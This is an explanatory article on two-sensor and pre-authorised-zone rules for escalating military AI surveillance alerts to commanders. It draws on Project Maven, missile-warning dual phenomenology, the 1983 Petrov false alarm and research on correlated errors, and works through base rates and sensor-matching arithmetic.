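# Two-sensor and pre-authorised zone rules for escalating alerts from military AI surveillance

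## What the rule decides and where it sits

Military surveillance systems collect more video, radar returns and intercepted signals than people can review. Armed forces therefore use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out the small share of observations that a person ought to see. An escalation rule governs the last step of this sorting by determining which of the AI's findings go to a commander, meaning someone with the authority to act on them.

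One possible rule combines two tests. The two-sensor test requires two independent sensors to report the same thing. The zone test requires the reported location to be inside a pre-authorised zone, which is an area that a named authority approved, with time limits and conditions, before the alert arose. An alert goes up to the commander if and only if it passes both tests.

No published military doctrine appears to contain this exact combination, but its parts are old. Missile-warning crews seek confirmation from two sensors that rely on different physical effects (dual phenomenology). Targeting staffs attach permissions to areas on a map. Reliability engineers wire safety equipment so that one faulty instrument cannot set it off alone. Most of what we can say about the combined rule comes by analogy from those fields, and its wording below is a reconstruction.

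### From sensor to commander

In a hypothetical case, a drone circles at night over a road near a military base, and a ground radar covers the same stretch. A truck comes down the road with a long object on its back.

The camera and the radar both record raw data on the truck. A computer-vision model (software trained on labelled examples to find objects in images) then draws a box round the truck in the video and attaches a label, say "rocket launcher", with a score for how well the pixels fit. This is a detection, an output from one sensor or model indicating that something of interest is present at a place and time. The radar's software also produces a detection, probably a cruder one, such as "vehicle, moving, 40 km/h".

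This stage can go badly, as it did when Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by applying AI to drone video, sent its first algorithms to Somalia. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a history of the programme, describes the result in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). The software picked up everything, and it assessed each still frame separately, so the marking on an object flickered on and off. The analysts very quickly stopped using it.

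Matching is partly a cure for that. Tracking software joins the detections from successive frames into one path, and other software compares detections across sensors. If the camera's truck and the radar's vehicle lie within, say, fifty metres and a few seconds of each other, the system treats them as one object. The matched group is an alert, which just means something the system may send to a person. (A lone detection can be an alert as well.)

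The system then applies the two tests. If the alert passes, the system escalates it for human review. The commander or a member of staff watches the video, asks whether a friendly convoy is due, and may notice that the long object is a load of pipes. Any decision about using force comes after this review and has its own legal checks. Often the right response will be milder, such as waking the guard or moving the drone closer.

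US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, says that AI helps with the initial screening of data and generates "points of interest", but that the tools do not make targeting decisions. Its spokesperson, Captain Timothy Hawkins, gave this account in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026), and no outside check accompanies it.

### The rule written out

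In plain pseudocode, the rule looks like this:

```
for each alert:
    agree  = two independent sensors report the same thing,
             close together in place and time
    inside = the location lies in an approved zone,
             and the approval is in force right now

    if agree and inside:     escalate to the commander
    if agree but not inside: send to an analyst at low priority
    if inside but not agree: point another sensor at it and test again;
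                             if there is still only one sensor, log it
    if neither:              log it
```

Only the "escalate" line follows from the rule itself. The designers choose what happens to the alerts that fail, and a strict version would discard them all. Discarding them saves the most attention but leaves no record from which anyone could later count what the rule had missed. Logging them keeps that record, but nobody learns of the alerts in time. Delivering them at low priority does inform an analyst, but it brings back some of the reading that the filter was there to remove. It also falls short of escalation, because the analyst has no authority to act.

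The pseudocode treats the two kinds of failure differently because the sensor and zone tests check different things. Agreement between sensors is evidence that the truck is there and carries a launcher, while the zone test checks whether an authority decided in advance that objects in that place deserve a commander's attention. A launcher one kilometre outside the boundary is as real as one inside it, so discarding an alert because of its location would discard good evidence when two sensors agree.

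The nearest published design comes from industry. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke et al., 2025), a white paper from the German sensor maker HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes a scenario for protecting a military camp with two security perimeters. An airborne sensor covers several square kilometres. Objects are tiny in its imagery, so the software detects them by their motion and can classify them only roughly, mostly by size. When something moves inside the outer perimeter, the system shows it to an officer and puts the guards on standby. The officer then turns steerable cameras on it for a closer look. The system logs each of the officer's confirming clicks.

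In the scenario, a group of people approaches from the east while a fast vehicle appears to the south. The close-up cameras show that the people are children playing and that the vehicle is a truck carrying armed men.

This example also has a zone and two sensors, but one sensor is enough to alert the officer to both events, and the second is used afterwards to tell them apart. Under the combined rule, the cameras would have to turn automatically, and neither the officer nor the guards would be alerted until they had. The example also shows that the phrase "report the same thing" is ambiguous. The airborne sensor and the camera both detect people approaching from the east, but they do not both indicate a threat. A working version of the rule has to specify which kind of agreement counts, because the children would reach the commander's screen if both sensors only had to detect people approaching,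 but not if both had to indicate a threat.

### False alarms, missed threats and base rates

A false alarm is a detection or alert with no real threat present, as when burnt toast sets off a household smoke alarm. A missed threat is any real threat that produces no escalated alert. A household may miss a fire because the alarm's battery is flat, or because the alarm sounded in an outbuilding and someone had arranged for alarms there not to ring in the house. An escalation rule can therefore cause a threat to be missed even though the sensors detected it.

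The base rate is how often a real threat is present among all the situations observed. Most kitchens are not on fire on most days, which is why people reach for a tea towel when the alarm goes off and not for the telephone. The same effect governs military alerts, and it's larger than most people expect. Suppose that 10,000 vehicles use the road past the base in a month and that ten of them carry attackers. The model flags nine of those ten, and it wrongly flags one in every hundred of the others. The figures are made up, but the arithmetic is general:

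- real alerts: 9 out of 10
- false alarms: about 100 out of 9,990
- share of alerts that are real: 9 out of 109, or about one in twelve

If the same model is used on a road where 1,000 of the 10,000 vehicles are hostile, it produces 900 real alerts and 90 false ones, so ten alerts in eleven are real.

This is also the best statistical case for a zone. If an authority draws the boundary around places where threats are common, alerts from inside it will be right more often than alerts from elsewhere, even with mediocre software. American planners have reasoned this way about war at sea. In the Carnegie Endowment interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) discussed the idea of a section of ocean that civilian ships have had time to leave. Whatever remains there is probably hostile, so an algorithm that can detect a ship without identifying it may be good enough.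 Manson presented this as an argument people had put to her and did not endorse it. The argument depends entirely on the civilians having left, and it concerned weapons, where a mistake does much more harm than a mistaken alert.

### Why anyone wants a filter

Maven shows the volume that such a rule would have to handle. The programme's main product, Maven Smart System, is a software platform owned by the US government and developed by the data company Palantir. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, it gathers drone video, satellite images, radar, signals intelligence and documents onto one map. Computer-vision models label possible targets, which appear in a yellow box on the user's screen, and human analysts remain responsible for validating the labels. CSIS describes no automatic two-sensor or zone gate in the system, so Maven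 is useful here only as an example of scale.

Central Command's installation drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (11 May 2026) puts output at around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models (the technology behind chatbots) and 5,000 a day afterwards. Spread evenly over 24 hours, that is one target every 86 seconds before and one every 17 seconds after. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency reported the same fivefold gain, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

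The 179 feeds and the official's fivefold gain both come from Manson's reporting, which GZERO Media also drew on, so seeing the numbers in several places adds little confirmation. Nobody has published what "processing" a target involves or how many of the 5,000 were correct. Manson said in the interview with Bateman that the language models speed up the steps around finding targets in imagery but do not find the targets themselves. If that is right, the rate at which items reach a decision can rise fivefold with no increase in the evidence behind each item.

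More recent reports also describe large-scale use. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) gave that figure in September. In October, Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026) gave a figure of about 6 million pages of text a day, and cited defence officials who say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the war with Iran. It is uncertain how much of that pace is due to the software. Manson herself told Hendrix that the 1,000 targets struck on the first day were not necessarily the result of AI.

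Staff numbers have fallen. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 to match the performance of the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, with roughly 20 staff instead of more than 2,000. Twenty people cannot closely check everything that 179 feeds produce, and the experience in Somalia suggests that people switch the software off when it requires them to try. A filter that removes most false alarms may determine whether people use a system or ignore it, which is the strongest practical argument for having some rule of this kind, whatever its exact terms.

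### Blocking an alert and blocking a weapon

If the same two tests applied to a missile launcher, it could fire only if two sensors agreed and the target was inside an approved area. Wrongly blocking a launch would leave the missile in place and let somebody look again, while wrongly permitting one might kill people who were no threat. Failing to fire can also lead to deaths, but strict rules on a weapon generally err towards restraint.

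Errors have different consequences when the decision is whether to pass on an alert. If an alert is wrongly blocked, the commander doesn't know there is a reason to wake the guard, send a patrol or ask for a better picture. A wrongly passed alert takes up attention, but someone must still make a decision before anything happens. Stricter tests are therefore not necessarily more cautious, and they might even block information that would have been a reason for restraint. In the camp scenario of Anneken and colleagues, the alert about people in the east leads to the discovery that they are children, and the system recommends asking the local police to escort them away.

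Others draw much the same line between informing and striking. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) limits "decision support" to cases where a human uses an AI system to make a decision, which excludes physical control such as steering a missile in its last seconds of flight. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) likewise separates AI that supports targeting decisions from autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without human intervention. Human Rights Watch still calls for a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions, partly because people under time pressure defer to the machine's output.

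In Maven, a user can select a detected target, compare the available weapons by distance and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result without leaving the interface. The software doesn't keep the alert and the strike far apart, so their separation depends on a person with authority who actually checks. GZERO Media recounts that Manson met an army targeter who was sceptical at first but found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets came up. If reviewers approve nearly everything that reaches them, the rule for passing alerts effectively controls the use of weapons, and wrongly passing an alert becomes nearly as dangerous as wrongly permitting a launch.

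Avoiding the word "target" does little to keep a location from being treated as one. When American staff began passing locations to Ukraine in 2022, they called them "points of information", a phrase chosen to stay just short of the legal definition of a target. Manson told Bateman that Ukraine sometimes moved to send a weapon at a location within seconds of the Americans finding it.

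## How two sensors are made to agree

### Matching two detections

Software matches detections by time, place and type, and its designers have to decide how large a gap in time and distance to allow and which labels are compatible. For example, on the road past the base, the camera might detect a truck at 02:14:07 and the radar a vehicle at 02:14:12, about sixty metres further along.

When a target is moving, the distance limit depends on the time limit. A truck at 40 km/h covers about 11 metres a second, so two perfectly accurate sensors that detect it five seconds apart will place it about 55 metres apart. Tracking software corrects for this by moving the earlier detection forward along the truck's estimated path, then checking whether the later detection falls inside a circle around the predicted position. Engineers call this circle a gate.

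The gate must be wide enough to allow for the sensors' errors. Suppose the camera's position errors have a standard deviation of about 30 metres in each direction, and the radar's about 60. The gap between their reports on the same truck then has a standard deviation, σ, of √(30² + 60²), or about 67 metres, in each direction. The share of such pairs that fall within a distance r of each other is 1 − exp(−r²/2σ²).

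A wider gate catches more true pairs but also more unrelated objects. If the unrelated objects the radar picks up are scattered at random, the chance that at least one lies inside the gate is 1 − exp(−density × area). For two such objects per square kilometre in each time window and a circular gate of 200 metres' radius (0.126 square kilometres), the chance is 1 − exp(−0.25), or about 22%.

| Matching radius | True pairs matched | Chance of an accidental match |
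|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 67% | 6% |
| 200 m | 99% | 22% |

The inputs are made up, but every design faces the same trade-off. With the wide gate, 22% of the camera's false alarms will match a radar detection purely by chance. Doubling the time window lets in twice as many unrelated detections and raises that figure to 39%. Real traffic produces more chance matches than random scatter would, because vehicles gather on roads and a truck usually has more neighbours than the average for the area would suggest.

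Checking that the two sensors' type labels are compatible makes accidental matches much less common. If only a quarter of the unrelated objects carry a label compatible with the camera's, the accidental-match rate at 200 metres drops from 22% to 6%, and the system keeps nearly all its true pairs. But the radar may identify an object as no more than a vehicle, and then only the camera supports the claim that it carries a launcher.

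Designers can also require the match to persist. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026), an analysis of China's missile-warning system, describes a proposal by three Chinese researchers to cut false alarms by combining several scans within a prediction gate. If each scan had an independent 22% chance of a coincidental match, three in a row would occur about 1% of the time. That estimate is too optimistic for a road, where a second truck driving behind the first stays inside the gate scan after scan.

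Matching software must also recognise when a single detection arrives twice. US missile-warning centres receive the same message over a fast link and over a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack, so their software deletes the second copy. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes this step, as well as a fault in which operators report one missile under two track numbers and then have to cancel one. In a two-sensor test, a copy that was not deleted could be counted as the second sensor's detection unless every message identifies the sensor that produced it.

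### Both, either, or a vote

Once the software can match detections, someone has to decide how many are enough. In a larger example, a surveillance system covers a million windows, each a small patch of ground over a short period, and 100 of them contain a real threat. Each of the two sensors detects 90% of the threats and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other windows. Their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other.

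One sensor gives 90 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Requiring both sensors to alert detects 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the threats and falsely flags only 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand, of the empty windows. That makes 81 true alerts and about 100 false ones. The share of alerts that are real rises from under 1% to about 45%, but missed threats rise from 10 to 19.

| Rule | Real threats escalated | Threats missed | False alarms escalated | Share of alerts that are real |
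|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 90 | 10 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Both of two | 81 | 19 | 100 | 45% |
| Either of two | 99 | 1 | 19,898 | 0.5% |
| Two of three | 97 | 3 | 298 | 25% |
| All of three | 73 | 27 | 1 | 99% |

If the million windows cover a month, the single sensor sends the commander about 336 alerts a day, and the pair sends six. The pair misses nine more threats but raises about 9,900 fewer false alarms, or one more missed threat for every 1,100 false alarms avoided. At two minutes per alert, reviewing 1,100 false alarms takes about 37 hours. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on what a missed threat does, and it can't be decided by formula.

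Of the 19 threats that the strict rule misses, 18 registered on one of the two sensors. They are among about 19,800 single-sensor detections, of which one in 1,100 is real. People could not review all of these detections, but an automated second check could, which is a reason to point another sensor at each one instead of deleting it.

The "either" rule suits cases where a miss is a disaster and a false alarm does little harm. A voting scheme such as two of three (engineers write "m of n") can produce fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single sensor, because one sensor can miss the threat without blocking the alert, and no sensor can raise the alert alone. But it needs three sensors covering the same ground, and many stretches of road have at most one.

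All these figures assume that the two detections must match closely. If the gate is 200 metres wide and the software accepts any vehicle on the radar as agreement, the traffic described earlier will match 22% of the camera's false alarms by chance. About 2,200 false alarms then pass the "both" rule instead of 100, and the share of alerts that are real drops from 45% to under 4%. A loose definition of agreement can therefore remove most of the second sensor's benefit, even when the sensors are fully independent. Errors that affect both sensors through a shared cause reduce the benefit further.

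A combined score adjusts the odds of a real threat according to each sensor's result, instead of counting votes. In the example, a detection is 90 times as likely in a window with a threat as in one without, so each detection multiplies the odds by 90. The odds start at 1 to 9,999, and two detections raise them to 8,100 to 9,999, which is the 45% in the table. A sensor that is watching but detects nothing multiplies the odds by about 0.1.

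The score has an advantage over the "both" rule when one sensor has an unusually good view. A camera result might be so clear that it occurs with 60% of threats but only one in ten thousand empty windows. Alone, it raises the chance of a real threat to about 38%, nearly as high as two ordinary detections would. If a working radar was covering the same spot and found nothing, the chance drops to about 6%. The "both" rule blocks the alert whether the radar found nothing or there was no radar there.

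Yes-or-no votes discard this kind of information. *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, from the German digital research institute bidt, notes that values such as brightness and size lie on a continuous range between "applies" and "does not apply". But the score requires someone to estimate all those ratios, and rare threats leave few examples to work from. It is also far easier for a commander to check whether two sensors reported a launcher than whether 38% was the right number.

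### Infrared first, radar later

Two-sensor confirmation is most developed in missile warning, where it is called dual phenomenology. The US version uses an infrared satellite and a radar. Missile warning is only an analogy for surveillance alerts, because the people who ultimately receive the warning may have to make decisions about nuclear war.

The satellites detect heat from the rocket's exhaust. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reports that the US Defense Support Program satellites used a row of about 6,000 infrared pixels that swept across the image of the Earth every ten seconds. A radar sends out radio pulses and detects their reflections, so it can follow a missile after the motor has burned out. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) reports that radars also measure a missile's path more accurately than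 satellites do, which helps in judging the size of an attack. Sunlight on a cloud can resemble a rocket plume in infrared, but it produces no radar echo.

Each sensor also has its own balance between speed and false alarms. Soviet Cold War satellites viewed US missile fields from a grazing angle, so that a missile's plume would stand out against black space. Forden and his co-authors believe the satellites' filters passed only a narrow band of infrared. Such a satellite can detect a missile at an altitude of 10 to 15 km if it uses a wavelength of 2.7 micrometres, but only at 30 to 40 km if it uses 4.3 micrometres. The designers gave up roughly the first minute of flight to reduce false alarms.

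Radar detects a missile much later than satellites do because the Earth's curvature blocks its view. Even when an intercontinental missile is near the top of its flight, about 1,200 km up, a ground radar can detect it only within about 3,600 km. A radar near the target can therefore track the missile for perhaps only the last ten to fifteen minutes of a half-hour flight. Radars placed far forward detect missiles earlier. Forden and colleagues estimated that satellites would have warned Russia of a US land-based launch within minutes, and tens of minutes before the missiles rose over the horizons of its radars.

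Waiting for both sensors uses up much of the time available for a decision. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) gives the US timetable for a retaliatory launch as 30 minutes, including at least five for the launch sequence. That leaves at most 25 minutes for the satellite detection, the radar detection, the operators' assessment, the call to the president and the president's decision. Submarine-launched missiles leave less time. Forden and colleagues estimated that a Trident missile from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow within ten minutes of the first radar detection, and one from the Pacific could have arrived with no warning at all.

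The two detections also happen far apart, at different stages of the flight. A satellite may detect a plume over Wyoming, and a radar may pick up warheads over the Arctic a quarter of an hour later. A fixed limit in metres and seconds could not match them, so the software has to project the missile's path and check whether the radar track appears where and when predicted. This is the same kind of gate as the truck's, on a much larger scale.

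A second satellite can confirm an alert without added delay. In *SBIRS* (Arms Control Wonk, 2008), Geoffrey Forden of MIT discusses a US satellite image in which low clouds shine brightly because the sun, the clouds and the satellite almost line up. Another satellite at a different angle usually won't see the same glint, and it can detect a real plume just as early. This "stereo" view also fixes the missile's position in three dimensions. But both satellites rely on infrared, so a second satellite offers less protection than radar against false alarms from other things that give off heat like a rocket.

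### How Strategic Command reports a launch

The fullest public description of how a military handles such evidence is a September 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, the headquarters for American nuclear forces. The Nautilus Institute obtained a redacted copy under freedom-of-information law. Hayes, its director, analysed the instruction in July 2026 and warns that newer rules may have replaced it. Space Operations Command (2022) describes a similar reporting chain. Warning units send sensor data to US Space Command's missile warning centres and to NORAD, the joint US–Canadian defence command, which pass assessments to the president and others.

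The instruction divides the work into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out a launch from background noise such as aurora or solar glare. Discrimination sorts launches by features such as direction and location to find those that threaten US interests, and resembles the zone test more than the two-sensor test. Notification sends the results to command centres. Strategic Command accepts in the instruction that operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but never reduce it to zero.

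Staff grade each type of sensor by how much of the threat area it covers. Green means 75% or more, yellow 25% to 74.9%, and red less than 25%. Warning coverage combines the infrared and radar grades to measure how well the system can provide dual phenomenology, which is detection by two sensors that rely on different physical signals. This lets a commander know in advance where a second sensor will be available. A battlefield version of the two-sensor rule would need the same kind of coverage map. Without it, nobody could tell whether a radar detected nothing because nothing was there or because it could not see the area.

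For missiles aimed at forces in a region, such as short-range Scuds, regional commanders adopted a different rule, which the instruction calls "assured" warning. Because these missiles arrive so soon, the commanders prioritise the fastest possible report over an unambiguous one and accept more false reports as a result. Strategic and regional warning start with the same evidence, since they share satellites and a control station, but the military waits for less confirmation when it has less time to respond.

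A rocket launched from the truck, a few kilometres from the base, would leave even less time than a Scud. The closer precedent is therefore the regional system, in which a single satellite report can set off a warning. A false regional warning may send soldiers into shelters unnecessarily, but that is less serious than a false strategic warning, which reaches the president.

In the regional system, the unit that first detects a launch opens a voice conference called First Detect First Report. It announces the launch and the nearest country of origin before anyone has finished checking the report, then polls the other members. The Missile Warning Center hears the report at the same time as the forces in the region, decides whether the event is real and what kind it is, and reads out a corrected summary. If the report was wrong, the unit sends a cancellation.

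NORAD's handling of strategic warning during the Cold War had a similar overlap. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, the command director contacted sensor sites around the world to check whether a launch was a valid threat, while the Pentagon's command centre was already starting a conference with the other headquarters. Most such conferences went no further, and a 1985 thesis that Hayes reproduces counts only six events that led to the more serious threat assessment conference. According to Falcone and colleagues, the next threshold is "medium or high confidence", when staff alert the White House.

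In US military practice, dual phenomenology governs how much confidence people place in a report and what they may do about it. People can see the report before a second sensor confirms it, whereas the combined rule would withhold it until then.

In peacetime, the instruction also requires an operator to take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, to send a missile report. This guards against accidental release, but it is not a two-sensor test because it adds no evidence that a missile exists. A site commander may drop the second action in a crisis or war. Strategic Command counts false reports (events that did not happen), mission failures (launches that an operator fails to report) and mistypings (reports that give the wrong missile category). Hayes also lists the time taken to obtain dual phenomenology among the criteria staff use to judge performance.

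Hayes is sceptical of the scheme's insistence on "unambiguous" information. He argues that real information is usually degraded and that procedures that assume otherwise are often misleading. The number of missiles to be tracked supports his view. He reports that a quiet shift at the satellite control base in Colorado may bring between six and twenty missiles, whereas recent wars have produced hundreds in a day. With that many tracks in the air at once, accidental matches become more likely for missiles too.

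### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow. Relations with the West were tense. Forden and colleagues recount that the United States was openly planning to place Pershing II and cruise missiles in Europe in response to Soviet SS-20s. Petrov was a software engineer who spent most of his time adjusting the programs that turned satellite signals into warnings. The satellite system, Oko, had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018).

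*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) gives the most careful account of the night. Seven satellites were working. The ground computer processed their data automatically and raised an alarm for a missile launch from US territory. A few minutes later it detected several more launches, enough to count as a "missile attack". Accounts differ on the number, with bidt giving five missiles and Forden's 2008 post giving about half a dozen.

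The computer sent the alarm to the headquarters of the early-warning army without waiting for Petrov. It appears to have reached the General Staff. Meanwhile his crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. They also looked at the satellite picture, which operators could view separately from the computer's assessment, and found no missiles in it. Petrov reported to the army's command centre that the alarm was false.

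He later gave several reasons. A surprise attack seemed unlikely even in that tense autumn, and he expected a real one to involve far more than a few missiles. He also knew that the system was new and had produced false alarms before. An official commission found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting conditions, and Podvig's 2002 history attributes the fault to reflected sunlight.

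The radars could contribute very little in those first minutes. Physics Today reports that ground radar, which Petrov considered more reliable, showed nothing unusual, and that it would not have picked up the missiles until minutes later. In September 1983 the Soviet Union had older radars at six sites around its edge. Larger radars at Pechora in the north and Gabala in Azerbaijan did not go into operation until 1984 and 1985. Over-the-horizon radar was supposed to detect launches in the United States by bouncing signals off the upper atmosphere, but it never worked well enough to play a significant part.

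The crew would therefore have seen an empty radar screen five minutes after the alarm whether or not the attack was real, so the empty screen did not change the odds of an attack. It became evidence only once any missiles would have risen above the radar's horizon. A strict rule that both sensors must agree would have stopped this false alarm, but it would also have held back a real one until the radar could detect the missiles. To be useful, the rule needs a record of when the second sensor should detect an attack, so that operators wait until then before treating a lack of detection as a "no".

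The picture did help. It came from the same satellite system, so it was hardly an independent sensor in the sense of dual phenomenology, but it let the crew bypass the software that had made the mistake. A second sensor feeding the same faulty program might have been less useful.

Many accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. bidt, for instance, says he chose not to pass on a warning that regulations required him to report. In Podvig's version, the alarm had already gone up the chain before Petrov gave his assessment. Podvig also argues that retellings have exaggerated the danger, because Soviet plans called for waiting until nuclear explosions confirmed an attack. In response to the alarm, the General Staff and political leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command, which opens the channels for a launch order without giving one. He thinks they would probably have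 recognised the alarm as false. His version is better sourced, since it draws on an interview with Petrov and on Soviet officers' memoirs, but he concedes that almost no documents are available.

In January 1995 the roles were reversed when a Russian radar raised an alarm and satellites helped to dismiss it. Norway had launched a large research rocket, a Black Brant XII, which a radar near Olenegorsk on the Kola peninsula detected. Forden and colleagues showed that the rocket's speed, height and falling stages closely resembled those of a submarine-launched Trident missile, so the identification was wrong even though the radar worked as intended. Norway had given notice of the launch, but Podvig thinks the most likely explanation is that the notice never reached the radar operators.

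This time the lack of a detection by the second sensor counted as evidence. Russian satellites were watching the US missile fields and would have detected a mass launch within minutes, so Russia could rule out an attack by land-based missiles. It could not rule out a submarine attack, because the satellites did not cover the oceans. Forden and colleagues suggest that this gap may explain why Russian leaders reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert.

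### Machine learning and China's warning system

Warning agencies now have more sensors than in 1983 and more data than their crews can read, and machine learning is an obvious way to combine the data. Falcone and colleagues expect it to relieve some of the pressure on operators, but they point out that missile attacks are so rare that developers would have to train the software on simulations, which depend on intelligence about other countries' weapons. A model trained too closely on known Russian and Chinese missiles might misjudge a new North Korean one.

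Rarity also makes the software hard to judge. With no attack to detect, a program that always output "no attack" would have a perfect record. Falcone and colleagues warn that a long run of correct negatives can persuade operators that a system is better than it is, especially when they receive only its conclusion and not the radar data. Petrov's crew, by contrast, had a picture to check. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a post on the Russian Nuclear Forces blog, objects more generally that people usually don't know how an AI system reached its assessment and so cannot be certain that it is right.

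China is building its warning system now that these methods are available. It has large radars and infrared satellites, according to a Pentagon report of December 2025, which give it the hardware for dual phenomenology. But Richter and Tom think it probably lacks the safeguard. Chinese military researchers have published several designs that feed measurements from many sensors into one model, which classifies an object as a ballistic missile or not. Once the model has merged the data, an operator may be unable to tell whether both radar and infrared supported the result or whether it came mainly from one strong signal.

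Richter and Tom acknowledge that merging sensor data into a combined score smooths out noise in any one sensor, keeps working when a sensor fails, and is fast. Dual phenomenology deliberately gives up some of these advantages to obtain a second, physically different confirmation. Richter and Tom argue that officers under time pressure may settle for a high-confidence merged verdict.

Richter and Tom's evidence about China's preferences is suggestive at best, and they say themselves that high confidence is impossible. They cite a 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, whose authors worried mainly about missed attacks, and public praise for an officer who removed security steps that slowed command. But a writer in the Chinese military's newspaper used the American false alarms of 1980 and the Soviet one of 1983 to argue against automatic retaliation, and Xi Jinping has affirmed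 that humans should stay in control of nuclear decisions. Technical journals are also a poor place to look for launch procedures, which any government would keep secret.

They also point out that cruise missiles and bombers give off much less heat than a ballistic missile's plume, so an infrared satellite may never provide the second confirmation. This limit applies well beyond China, because a two-sensor test only works against threats that both sensors can detect. Near the base, a small drone may be too faint for the radar, and a man on foot carrying a rocket may look like any other pedestrian. A rule that always requires both sensors would block those alerts even if the camera had a clear view.

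A system can merge sensor data and still apply a two-sensor test if it also keeps each sensor's result. Richter and Tom mention separate assessments for each type of sensor as one sign that a country still practises dual phenomenology. The commander's screen would then list the camera and radar results separately, and whether each sensor had a clear view, next to any combined score.

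## How sensors and models come to share errors

A commander whose screen lists camera and radar results separately can see that both sensors reported a launcher, but not whether the two reports are independent evidence of one. In the example of a million windows, two sensors that each raised a false alarm in 1% of empty windows did so together in only one in ten thousand. That figure holds only if their errors are independent.

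Independence would require the radar to raise false alarms in 1% of all empty windows, and also in 1% of those where the camera had just raised one. The probability of a joint false alarm is then the product p₁p₂. If the errors are correlated, a second term appears:

P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that always occur together. The square root is the product of the two sensors' standard deviations, where a false alarm counts as 1 and its absence as 0. If both false-alarm rates are 0.01, p₁p₂ is 0.0001 and the square root is 0.0099, which is 99 times as large. Even a ρ of 0.1 therefore makes the second term about ten times the first.

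| Correlation between false alarms | False alarms that pass the "both" rule | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 45% |
| 0.01 | 199 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 1,090 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 5,049 | 1.6% |

The table keeps the number of real alerts at 81. (A correlation of 0.1 between the sensors' misses would raise it slightly, to 82, because the sensors would more often succeed together as well.)

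In this example, a correlation of 0.1 raises the chance of a false alarm from the radar, after one from the camera, from 1% to about 11%. The radar's agreement then multiplies the odds of a real threat by about 8, instead of by 90 as it would if the errors were independent. A report that gives a correlation also needs to give the error rates, because they limit how high the correlation can be. If the camera's false-alarm rate is 1% and the radar's is 0.1%, the correlation can't exceed about 0.31, even if every false alarm from the radar coincides with one from the camera.

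Reliability engineers often use a simpler description, the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from causes that affect all components at once and that the rest are independent. For two sensors with the same false-alarm rate p, the joint rate is βp + ((1−β)p)². A β of 0.1 gives 1,081 joint false alarms, almost the same number as a correlation of 0.1 gives.

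The model is useful for judging whether to add a third sensor. With independent errors, requiring all three to agree cuts false alarms from 100 to 1. With β at 0.1, it cuts them only from 1,081 to 1,001, while missed threats still rise from 19 to 27. Removing a shared cause would prevent far more false alarms. The model's weakness is that it assumes every shared cause affects all the sensors, whereas fog may blind two cameras and leave the radar working. More detailed engineering models assign a separate probability to each group of components.

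### Separate programmers, the same mistakes

The best-known test of independence used radar-warning software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote of the programs' outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

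Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar reflections, decided whether they came from a threat and, if so, signalled the launch of an interceptor. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

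Knight and Leveson's programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed on the same case 1,255 times, and on two occasions eight failed at once. That is about ten times the roughly 126 joint failures that the published failure rates imply if the programs had failed independently. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 threshold for rejecting independence with 99% confidence.

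Some of the shared faults were mistakes in geometry. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. The shared faults found in the preliminary analysis all appeared at both universities, so a common background at one of them doesn't explain the pattern. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as the others.

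These were small programs for a single problem, and Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to others. They concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted. Because every program also received the same data, the experiment is a better guide to two algorithms analysing one image than to a camera and a radar.

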